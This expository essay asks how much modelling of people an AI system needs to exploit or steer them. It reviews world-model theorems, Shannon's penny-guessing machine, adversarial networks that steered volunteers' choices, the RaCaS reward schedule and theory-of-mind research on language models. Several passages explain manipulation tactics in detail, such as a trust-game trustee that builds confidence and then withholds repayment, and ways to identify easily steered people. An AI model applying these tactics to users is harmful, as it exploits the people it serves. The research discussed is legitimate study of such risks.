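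Wentworth also works out when an optimal regulator must build a model. It has to receive information before using it, have reason to store as little as possible, and later face one of many possible tasks that call for different information. A con artist who chats with a widow on Monday, without knowing what she will ask on Tuesday, is in roughly this position. The notification app doesn't meet these conditions because its task is the same every day.

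Two results from Google DeepMind give the premise better support, and they also tie the need for a model to the range of situations a system can handle. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that must keep making good decisions when their environment changes. It measures their performance by regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. It proves that, in almost all such tasks, an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what, and that the model is exact if regret is zero.

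In the notification example, suppose that late-night users tend to be more susceptible because anxious people sleep badly. If the app launches in a town with a large hospital, many of its late-night users will be nurses coming off shift, and the old rule will pick the wrong people. To choose well after every such change, a system would have to capture the causal links between anxiety, sleep and opening the app, not just a correlation. The theorem doesn't cover every form of exploitation, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its score. Choosing an advertisement to suit a person's current mood may fit that assumption, but gradually changing their beliefs does not.

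The 2025 result does cover agents that change their surroundings. Richens and colleagues considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They proved that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps.

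The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a researcher wants to learn how likely a certain message is to get a reply. She lets the agent choose between getting at most r replies to its next ten messages and getting more than r. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If its choice switches when she raises r to around 3, the probability of a reply must be roughly 30%. She can infer the probability from the agent's choices, even if nobody trained the agent to make predictions, because it couldn't choose well without that information.

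By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. It has to pick the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely each result is. The bandit algorithm is such an agent, since it only has to pick the message that gets more opens today.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The first and third assumptions can fail with people, who hide their moods and may never trust a stranger again after losing their savings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces*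 (2026) shows that the agent's model has to be accurate only for the transitions that matter to its goals. An agent that sells loans might need an accurate model only of how people respond to loan offers.

The "world model" in these results is a set of probabilities for what happens next. Applied to people, it could predict their behaviour without any account of what they believe or want. So even where the theorems apply, they don't show that exploitation requires a model of mental states, which the argument needs for its second premise to be plausible.

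The premise is therefore roughly right about a system that must exploit people reliably in new situations, with changing goals and no chance to practise, but wrong about one that works in a fixed setting, gets quick feedback and can keep going despite frequent failures. A system without a model can sometimes cope with a new setting too, by searching again, as the bronze-cuckoo chick may do in a thornbill's nest. For the notification app, a new search takes one day and 10,000 messages. A single fixed setting can also include many people, because an app with a hundred million users can send them all the same message.

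## How small a model is enough to outguess or steer a person?

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two researchers at Bell Laboratories, each built a real precursor to the coin-guessing program, a machine that played "matching pennies" against their colleagues. The machine and the person each secretly pick heads or tails. The machine wins if the picks match, and otherwise the person wins. The machines' predictive models had to be tiny because their memories consisted of electrical relays.

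### Patterns in heads and tails

A person can hold such a machine to winning half the plays on average, whatever it does, by picking heads or tails at random with equal probability. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy, because if both sides use it, neither can do better by changing alone. It is safe, but it gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. Exploitative play tries to gain from them by betting on a pattern. If someone picks heads 60% of the time, a machine that always picks heads wins 60% of the plays. But that machine is predictable too, and it will lose every play if the person notices and switches to tails.

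The machines had a chance of winning because people are bad at choosing randomly. Satat notes in *Mind Reader*, a student project that rebuilt the game, that people find it extremely hard to make each pick independent of earlier ones. Someone who has just lost twice with heads is likely to react to those losses, and may well react the same way next time.

Hagelbarger described his machine, SEER, in a 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. He thought a machine that could adjust to changing surroundings might be useful to the telephone industry. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues set out its rule and rebuilt the machine in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020). SEER recorded three facts: whether it won the play before last, whether it then repeated its pick or changed it, and whether it won the last play. Each fact has two possible values,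 so there are eight states.

For each state, SEER had a counter that ran from −3 to +3. After each play, it added one if repeating its previous pick would have won and subtracted one if changing would have won. The limits at −3 and +3 reduced the influence of old plays. SEER also recorded whether it had won its last two plays in that state. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter three times out of four on average. If it had lost both, it picked at random, so that a clever opponent couldn't keep beating it with the same trick.

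Shannon's machine was simpler and needed about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, but described them from the player's side. For each one, it stored only whether the player had repeated or changed their pick the last two times that situation came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it picked at random. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes a 1953 memo in which Shannon explained this.

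Suppose the player repeats a pick after winning and changes it after losing. The first eight plays could go like this.

| Play | What the player has just done | Machine's pick | Player's pick | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 2 | – | Heads (random) | Tails | Player |
| 3 | Lost, changed, won | Tails (random) | Tails | Machine |
| 4 | Won, repeated, lost | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
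| 5 | Lost, changed, won | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 6 | Won, repeated, lost | Heads (random) | Tails | Player |
| 7 | Lost, changed, won | Tails (predicted) | Tails | Machine |
| 8 | Won, repeated, lost | Heads (predicted) | Heads | Machine |

Before play 7, the player has been in the situation "lost, changed, won" twice and repeated their pick both times, so the machine predicts another repeat. On play 8 it predicts a change for the same kind of reason. The player has picked four heads and four tails in an order that looks fairly random, and may not know they are following a rule. On play 9 the situation is "lost, changed, lost", which is new, so the machine goes back to guessing.

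Shannon's machine stored two choices for each of eight situations. That takes 16 bits, less than a computer uses to store the word "heads". A South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone says the machine beat every challenger with those 16 bits, though this is weaker evidence than a count of wins and losses would be.

The two machines also played each other for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues repeated the match in software, Shannon's machine won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. Its short memory probably helped, because it drops a prediction after one failure. Once SEER's counter has reached +3, it takes four contrary plays to turn negative, although SEER stops relying on it after two losses.

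Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program with no fixed limit on memory. It finds the longest run of recent plays that has occurred before and predicts that the same play will follow as last time. It beat both older machines and usually beat people, though the team published no scores for the games against people. The program rarely used the extra memory, relying on a run of more than four plays in only 12 of 2,000 predictions against Shannon's machine. A game of 200 plays contains few long runs that repeat, so a larger model of a single player has little to learn from.

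### A network trained to steer choices

The penny machines exploited choices people were going to make anyway. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a small model can also change people's choices. They used two neural networks. The first, called the learner model, imitates people. It is a recurrent network, which updates a small internal state after every choice, so its next prediction can depend on everything that has happened so far. They trained it on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions.

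The second network, the adversary, controls what the person sees or wins. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the target behaviour occurred. They trained it on the learner model because training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than they could ask of volunteers. When a real person later did the task, the learner model updated its state after each of the person's choices, and the adversary used that state to select its next action.

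The learner models were very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the first task, eight for the second and three for the third. A recurrent network of this type with ten units has a few hundred parameters. The adversary in the first task was larger, with two layers of 128 units and an output layer of four, or roughly 19,000 parameters. The smallest version of Llama 2 has several hundred thousand times as many.

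In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The adversary assigned the rewards to get people to choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target more. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 484 people in an earlier study. They then tested the adversary on 157 other people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On average, these people chose the target 70% of the time.

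The adversary did this by assigning the other square's rewards to trials when people were unlikely to choose it. Suppose the target is on the left and someone has just won there three times in a row. They will probably choose left again, so the adversary assigns a reward to the right-hand square on the next trial. The person goes left and never sees that reward. The adversary has used up one of the 25 rewards it had to give the right-hand square, and the person still thinks that square never gives rewards.

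In simulations with the learner model, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without weakening the preference much. If the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary put more rewards on the target for a while. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after each unrewarded try, when they were least likely to choose it again.

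Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that psychologists often use to model human choice. A Q-learner stores an estimated value V for each option. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r (1 or 0), it updates that option's value to V + α(r − V), where α sets the speed of learning. It then tends to choose the option with the higher value. If α is 0.3 and both values start at 0, one reward on the left raises the left's value to 0.3, and a later failure lowers it only to 0.21. The right's value stays at 0 until choosing it earns a reward. A few early rewards can therefore keep a Q-learner choosing the same option for a long time, and the adversary learned to give it only a few in the first half of the task. The adversary used up the other square's rewards near the end, while rewarding the target more often to offset them.

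This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Against the network that imitated people, it succeeded only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network. Performance dropped by a similar amount in the other direction, with the adversary trained to steer people reaching 55.2% against a Q-learner. These results all come from simulations, and nobody has tried the Q-learning adversary on live volunteers. But they suggest that a small model has to capture the right habits. Some of the simulated people switched back and forth in a way that a method designed for Q-learners did not exploit.

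The second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol (90% of trials) and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the symbols and had no information about the person doing the task, so it was closer to an app that sends everyone the same sequence of messages. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random. The 139 people who got the adversary's order averaged 11.7, about 23% more. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

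The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money, worth one cent each, and decided how much to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the trustee, who could return any share of it. The adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as possible. If a wary person invested only 4 units in an early round, the adversary would receive 12 and might return 9, giving the person a profit of 5 units and a reason to invest more. Once they did, the adversary cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. Against 209 people, it made significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

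It is a familiar confidence trick, and the learner model behind it had three units. Dezfouli and colleagues had taught neither network about trust or greed. They also used the same learner model to train a second trustee, changing only the objective, which was now to leave both players with equal earnings. This trustee also started generously, so that people would invest enough to make an even split possible, but then repaid in proportion to what they invested. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the exploitative trustee or the random one.

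### A rule that rewards patience

The task with two squares came from the Choice Engineering Competition. Dan and Loewenstein announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether mathematical models influence people better than psychological rules of thumb do. Teams submitted ways of assigning the 25 rewards on each side. A static entry fixed one sequence in advance for everyone, out of about 6 × 10^46 possible sequences. A dynamic entry was a program that decided each reward based on the person's earlier choices.

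Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein simulated some entries against a Q-learner. A rule of thumb that put all the target's rewards first and all the others last led it to choose the target 55% of the time. The best static sequence for a Q-learner raised this to 64%, and a dynamic program raised it to 70%. When they designed the rewards for a different model of choice, the static sequence got 53% and the dynamic program 52%, both worse than the rule of thumb. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, optimizing against the wrong model removed most of the benefit.

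The entry with the strongest effect on real people used no trained model. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a program they wrote called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). They started from a hunch that people like regularity and will keep doing something to see a pattern continue. RaCaS at first rewards every second click on the target, then every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26 and every fifth from trial 41. In the last 40 trials the rewards become more frequent again.

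The pattern stops if the person tries the other side and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switches to an easier version. The program places rewards on the other side only when it is also about to reward the target, since a person who has worked out the pattern will be clicking the target then. Any rewards left for the other side go into the final trials.

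RaCaS is little more than a list of instructions about counting clicks. People who played against two nearly identical versions of it chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Dezfouli and colleagues got almost exactly the same result with two neural networks, although their volunteers were different and nobody has compared the methods directly.

The rule worked partly because people who rarely visited the other side rarely found its rewards. That side then seemed worse to them than it was, so they visited it even less. The design doesn't prove the hunch behind it, because RaCaS also gave early rewards only to the target and hid the other side's rewards well. Those two features could have produced much of the effect even if people don't like patterns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't tell whether people wanted regularity, a feeling of control or less risk.

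In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the competition's organizers reach the opposite conclusion, that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). CATIE combines several tendencies that psychologists have seen in people, such as repeating the last choice and occasionally trying something else. The CATIE schedule clearly beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition.

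Both papers can be right because they describe different parts of the competition. Dan and Loewenstein had planned to judge the static and dynamic entries separately. CATIE did best among the static schedules, while RaCaS was a dynamic program that could respond to each person's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues estimate that their two versions of RaCaS beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. But a dynamic program can always do at least as well as a static one by giving the same rewards whatever the person chooses, so RaCaS's lead over CATIE doesn't show that intuition beats mathematics. A fair test would compare RaCaS with a dynamic program that used CATIE to decide each reward.

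On how little a system needs to know, the two results agree better than their titles suggest. Both relied on knowledge of psychology that was not necessarily in the program that dealt with the volunteers. For RaCaS, three researchers supplied that knowledge and turned it into a few rules. For CATIE, it was partly in the theory and partly in the numbers. Dezfouli and colleagues had no theory about why people choose as they do, and their networks learned the relevant habits from the recorded choices of 484 people. A static schedule is a list of 200 yes-or-no entries and contains no model of anyone, so someone who inspected only the finished program could easily underestimate what it can do to people.

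### What four units can reveal

Another advantage of small models is that researchers can look inside them. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted recurrent networks with only four units to people's choices in a two-option task and a go/no-go task like the ones above. They compared several network sizes in 25 rounds of testing on data held back from training, and the four-unit networks performed best in every round.

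With so few units, they could work out where the network would settle if the same event kept happening, for example if a person kept choosing the left option and getting no reward. They then compared these resting points in ordinary play and in play against an adversary. In the two-option task, only the response to not winning changed noticeably. For one of the two options, the settled preference after an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, or from about 44% to 75%. This fits with the adversaries' task, because they have few rewards to give and so must get people to carry on without them.

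George and colleagues also found that a person's network in ordinary play predicted how much the adversary would change them, with a correlation of −0.60. If this holds up, a company could use four numbers from an innocent-looking game to target the people who are easiest to steer, though George and colleagues suggest using such measurements to detect manipulation early.

However, the correlation may partly reflect how much room people had to move, not just how susceptible they were. For each extra unit of log-odds in the starting point, the change was 0.86 units smaller. If an adversary brought everyone to the same end point, those who started furthest from it would move the most, and this figure would be exactly 1.

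### Winning at chess without a queen

All these tasks are simple enough that a person has few ways to be clever. Chess is much harder, and it shows the difference between equilibrium and exploitative play. A standard engine such as Stockfish searches for the move that does best against the strongest possible reply. That move is good against anyone, so the engine needs no information about the opponent.

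This approach works badly when the engine starts without a queen. Every move loses against perfect replies, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves. To have a chance, it must choose moves that a person is likely to answer wrongly, even if a perfect opponent would punish them.

Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, outguess or steer human opponents in "odds" games, in which the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the free chess site Lichess, compares them to a rock-paper-scissors player who stops choosing at random and throws paper because the opponent seems to like rock. In one position, Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, although this objectively makes its position worse. It also steers games towards unusual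 pawn arrangements that few people have played.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that the version of the chess engine that starts without a knight plays at or above the level of a strong grandmaster. The version that starts without a queen performs at a rating between 2000, the level of a strong club player, and 2700, depending on how much time the players have. The developers mention running several games at once on a single gaming graphics card.

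These estimates come from games that people chose to play against the bots, not from a controlled experiment. Players also chose the handicap and the time limit. They could give up after one game if a handicap seemed hopeless, or play hundreds if they enjoyed it and learn the bot's habits. Fast games favour the computer because time pressure flusters people. The developers planned a leaderboard that counted only four time limits, to get more consistent data. Ratings on chess websites also tend to be higher than official ones, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Magnus Carlsen's 2839.

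It is also unclear how much the bots' success depends on anything specifically human. The first versions used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. Their play worsened quickly as the handicap grew. With a bishop missing, the network sometimes seemed to play as if the bishop were still there. The developers then introduced a network trained on games in which White was the stronger player, and it played much better with several pieces missing. They had already noticed that the best settings were similar for small and large handicaps, and concluded that it was most important to play a reasonable opening and avoid forced trades. That approach would work against almost any weaker opponent, including a computer.

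Chess programmers have also built more direct models of people. Maia, a neural network trained on people's online games, predicts the move a human player of a given strength would make instead of trying to win. An engine could practise against Maia as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary practised against its ten-unit imitation. Leela's own strength at chess would still matter a great deal, because a trap is useless if the engine can't calculate what to do when someone falls into it. The tasks with pennies and squares involved no such skill.

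### One cent at a time

Very little money was at stake in most of these experiments. A volunteer who met RaCaS earned about 25 cents in rewards, which is what someone choosing at random would expect. Volunteers who divided their choices fairly evenly between the two sides earned about 28 cents, so being steered cost a typical person about three cents. In the trust game, an investor who kept everything was sure of two dollars, but even that isn't much reason to think carefully. People might be more careful with their savings, but they might also be more anxious or hopeful, and the experiments can't show which would matter more.

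The tasks also restricted people to picking one of two options or deciding how much to invest. People could not ask a friend, look up the odds, or walk away and come back the next day. They also didn't know that anything was working against them. Someone who knew they were playing Shannon's machine could beat its predictions by tossing a coin. The adversaries could do nothing outside their task. The one that learned to arrange symbols in the go/no-go test can't play the trust game, and none of them can talk, unlike CICERO, a program that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy.

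Attempts to steer people in everyday life have had much weaker effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, the estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. This is partly because a nudge usually gets one attempt, while RaCaS had 100 trials with immediate feedback and complete control over what the person won.

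However, some experimental conditions made steering harder than it would be in a business. The rule of 25 rewards for each side was meant to make the contest interesting, and no shop or casino has to make its rivals' products equally rewarding. The adversaries had only a few hundred people's records to learn from, and those people differed slightly from the ones they were tested on, which may be why the result in the two-squares task fell from 76.4% in simulation to 70% with real people. An app that has recorded millions of choices by its own users, on the same screen where it will make its next offer, has neither problem.

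## Does predicting people amount to representing their motives?

In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, the small networks that steered people's choices could also predict them, but this doesn't show whether the networks represented anything like a belief or a motive. The premise that modelling human psychology takes general capability is plausible only for systems that represent mental states, so researchers need a way to recognise such systems.

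### Three tests

Suppose Maya takes an umbrella whenever the radio forecasts rain. One program has learned only this link, while another represents that Maya expects rain and wants to stay dry. Both programs make the same predictions as long as she listens to the radio every morning.

One way to tell them apart is to test them in situations unlike those in training. If Maya oversleeps and misses the forecast, she will probably leave without her umbrella. The program that represents her beliefs can predict this, while the other still predicts that she will take it. A correct prediction isn't conclusive, though, because a program may have learned another shallow link, such as one between being late and leaving without an umbrella.

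Researchers can also look for the representation inside the system. They often train a probe, a simple formula that reads some fact, such as whether Maya expects rain, from a network's internal numbers. But a probe may find information that the network never uses.

The third test is intervention, in which researchers change only the numbers that seem to represent Maya's belief. If the program now predicts that she will leave the umbrella at home, those numbers were affecting its predictions. The same tests work for motives and biases. If a system represents how much more a person minds losses than enjoys gains, changing that quantity should alter its predictions about both bets and insurance.

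### Agents in a maze

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict how simulated agents would move around small mazes. Each agent preferred one of four objects but had to visit a star first. In the main experiment on false beliefs, the agents could see only the five-by-five square of cells around them, whereas ToMnet received the whole maze. One part of ToMnet summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier mazes, another summarised what the agent had done so far in the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next moves.

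The researchers then gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief expects her to look in the basket. In the maze, an agent passed its preferred object on the way to a star, and the objects sometimes swapped places when it reached the star. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it tended to go back to where the object had been. ToMnet predicted this pattern for agents that weren't in its training data, even though its own input included the swap. A version trained without swaps gave similar results.

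This is good evidence of generalisation, but ToMnet might have learned a simpler rule, that agents react to nearby changes and ignore distant ones, without representing what they believe. It also predicted that distant swaps would have some influence on the agents' behaviour, so it hadn't learned a sharp limit to their vision.

The evidence from inside ToMnet is better for preferences and habits than for beliefs. When Rabinowitz and colleagues forced its summaries of agents to be compact, the summaries sorted agents by preferred object and by how far they could see. They also unexpectedly split a group of agents without memory into those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise. ToMnet passed a modest intervention test for this habit. When the researchers gave the prediction network the average summary for one group or the other, its predicted routes changed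 accordingly.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to identify what agents believed, but they needed the agents' own reports of their beliefs as training data. They expected this method not to scale to the real world, where such reports are scarce and people have beliefs about countless things. ToMnet shows that a narrow system can learn something about simple goals and points of view, though the agents it modelled were programs rather than people.

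### Ten million human choices

Centaur is a general language model trained further on the choices of real people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion parameters, and trained it on text versions of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 participants made over ten million choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one processor.

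The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training and on experiments outside the training set. They scored each model by the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Converting the average scores back into probabilities gives a kind of typical value for p. The specialised models in the table are psychologists' own models of each task.

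| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The second test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets in a game that Centaur had trained on. The third test was harder. It used three slot machines, and Centaur had trained on games with two and with more than three, but never three. Another test covered logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur also did well on six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Smaller models and models without the extra training did well less consistently.

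In another experiment, people predicted the moves of human players or of an artificial player with matching statistics. Like them, Centaur had difficulty with the artificial player, predicting its moves with 35% accuracy, compared with 64% for human players. This suggests that Centaur had picked up some expectations specific to people.

Critics think much of Centaur's success comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat specialised models even when they removed the description of the task and left the person's earlier choices. When they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models on some other tasks. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from being better than the specialised models at tracking habits like those that Shannon's penny machine exploited.

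Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran further tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. It also beat them on all four when the instructions told it always to answer "J", which Liu and Ding take as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. That result is ambiguous, because the text still showed that the person wasn't pressing J every time, so a good forecaster would discount the instruction even if it understood it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using more than the sequence of choices.

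In other tests, Centaur performed well outside human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news story, reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also got it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time by different means. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't amount to explaining it, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

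Binz and colleagues have not published a point-by-point answer that settles these criticisms. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they hadn't responded to its questions about a newer critique before publication. In their original paper, they anticipated part of the complaint by describing turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. They also showed how a predictive model might help with that step. In one experiment, people used expert ratings to choose between two products. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple rule missed, and revised the rule to combine two rough strategies, counting good ratings and trusting the best expert. The revised rule fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this approach by using AI agents to build theories from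 Centaur's simulated participants and checking those theories against ten human experiments.

Centaur generalises well in many settings, but there is little evidence about how it works internally. Its internal activations predicted brain scans of people playing a game better than Llama's did. This result doesn't identify a representation of a motive in Centaur, and Binz and colleagues left the search for particular representations to later work.

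### Beliefs inside language models

Researchers have looked much harder for beliefs inside ordinary language models. The early evidence came from the models' behaviour. In work first released in 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief stories about as often as young children. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make such a model fail. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests and found that adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

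Some models still did badly on harder tests. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that confuse models. Accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Those models are now old, and GPT-4 reached adult level on a different test of nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks. But neither result shows how a model arrives at its answers.

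Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested this by changing a model's internal state. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. They identified a small part of the model's internal state that held a colour, and another that selected whether to answer from Anna's belief or from reality. Copying the colour part from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup changed the answer from blue to red. This worked for questions about both belief and reality, so that part held a colour without marking whether it was the believed or the real one. Changing the selecting part switched the answer between the belief and the fact given in the same text.

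In other texts, the model had to work out a character's belief from what the character had seen. If Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but didn't see Ben repaint it red, she should still think it is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character had seen, the model's answer changed in 99% of cases. They also varied the order of events so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned. These controls make shallow tricks a less likely explanation than they were for Kosinski's results, although the texts were short and the answers were always colours or, in one check, materials.

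Sahin and colleagues asked whether language models use this kind of machinery only to reason about minds. They gave two models matched problems about out-of-date beliefs, out-of-date photographs and copied variables in computer code. In one belief problem, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner moves it to Juniper Lane after she drives away. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The models used many of the same attention heads (components that carry information between words) to detect that a belief, a photograph or a copied variable no longer matched the current facts.

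Sahin and colleagues then measured how these heads' activity differed between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while one of the models was answering a question about beliefs. This shifted its answers towards the other location slightly more than adding a difference measured on beliefs did. A difference measured on the code problems had about three quarters of the effect. The model therefore seems to treat Alice's belief partly as an out-of-date record. But in people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has other mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they didn't test desires or intentions.

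A model's size affects how well it infers beliefs, but it needn't be large to do so. In Steele and colleagues' tests, three models with about 3 billion parameters did not reliably infer a character's beliefs from what the character saw, while three with about 7 billion did. One of the smaller models got 87% right overall, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the order of events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which probes of two 7-billion-parameter models could distinguish the models' representations of a character's belief and of the true state of affairs. It also reports that such representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

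*Mechanist* (2026) found attention heads involved in handling beliefs in a model with only a billion parameters, and disabling them impaired that ability. This need not contradict Steele and colleagues, because tracking a belief stated in a text is probably easier than inferring one from what somebody saw.

### Is successful prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would give less weight to what is inside the system. People often predict a chess program's moves by supposing it wants to protect its queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in detail. By extension, a chatbot has a model of Anna's mind if the best way to predict the chatbot is to suppose it knows what Anna believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite Dennett for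 a similar standard, which judges people's models of one another by how useful they are for prediction and planning, not by how closely they match the brain.

On Dennett's view, a program can predict people without knowing their beliefs. Someone who credited the simpler umbrella program with knowing Maya's beliefs would wrongly expect it to predict correctly on the morning she overslept. Whether a program counts as knowing someone's beliefs therefore depends mostly on how well its predictions generalise.

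Other philosophers think that the right behaviour can come from the wrong kind of process. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only be looking things up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related objection to Centaur, that outputs alone can't distinguish real cognition from an imitation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses the "theory-theory", which holds that a theory of mind resembles a scientific theory. On this view, a system would need to represent something like connected causes, so that one desire could help explain many actions.

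A table like Block's would be impossibly large, so any real system that handles many new situations must use something more compact. Generalisation is therefore better evidence of inner structure in a real system than in a thought experiment. But the machinery that beliefs share with photographs and code suggests that this structure may not divide neatly into beliefs and desires. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet philosophers' conditions for belief.

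The dispute matters less for whether a system can exploit people than for whether it models their psychology. If a system reliably identifies when someone will agree to a bad loan, that person is harmed just as much whether or not the system represents their motives.

### Which parts take general capability?

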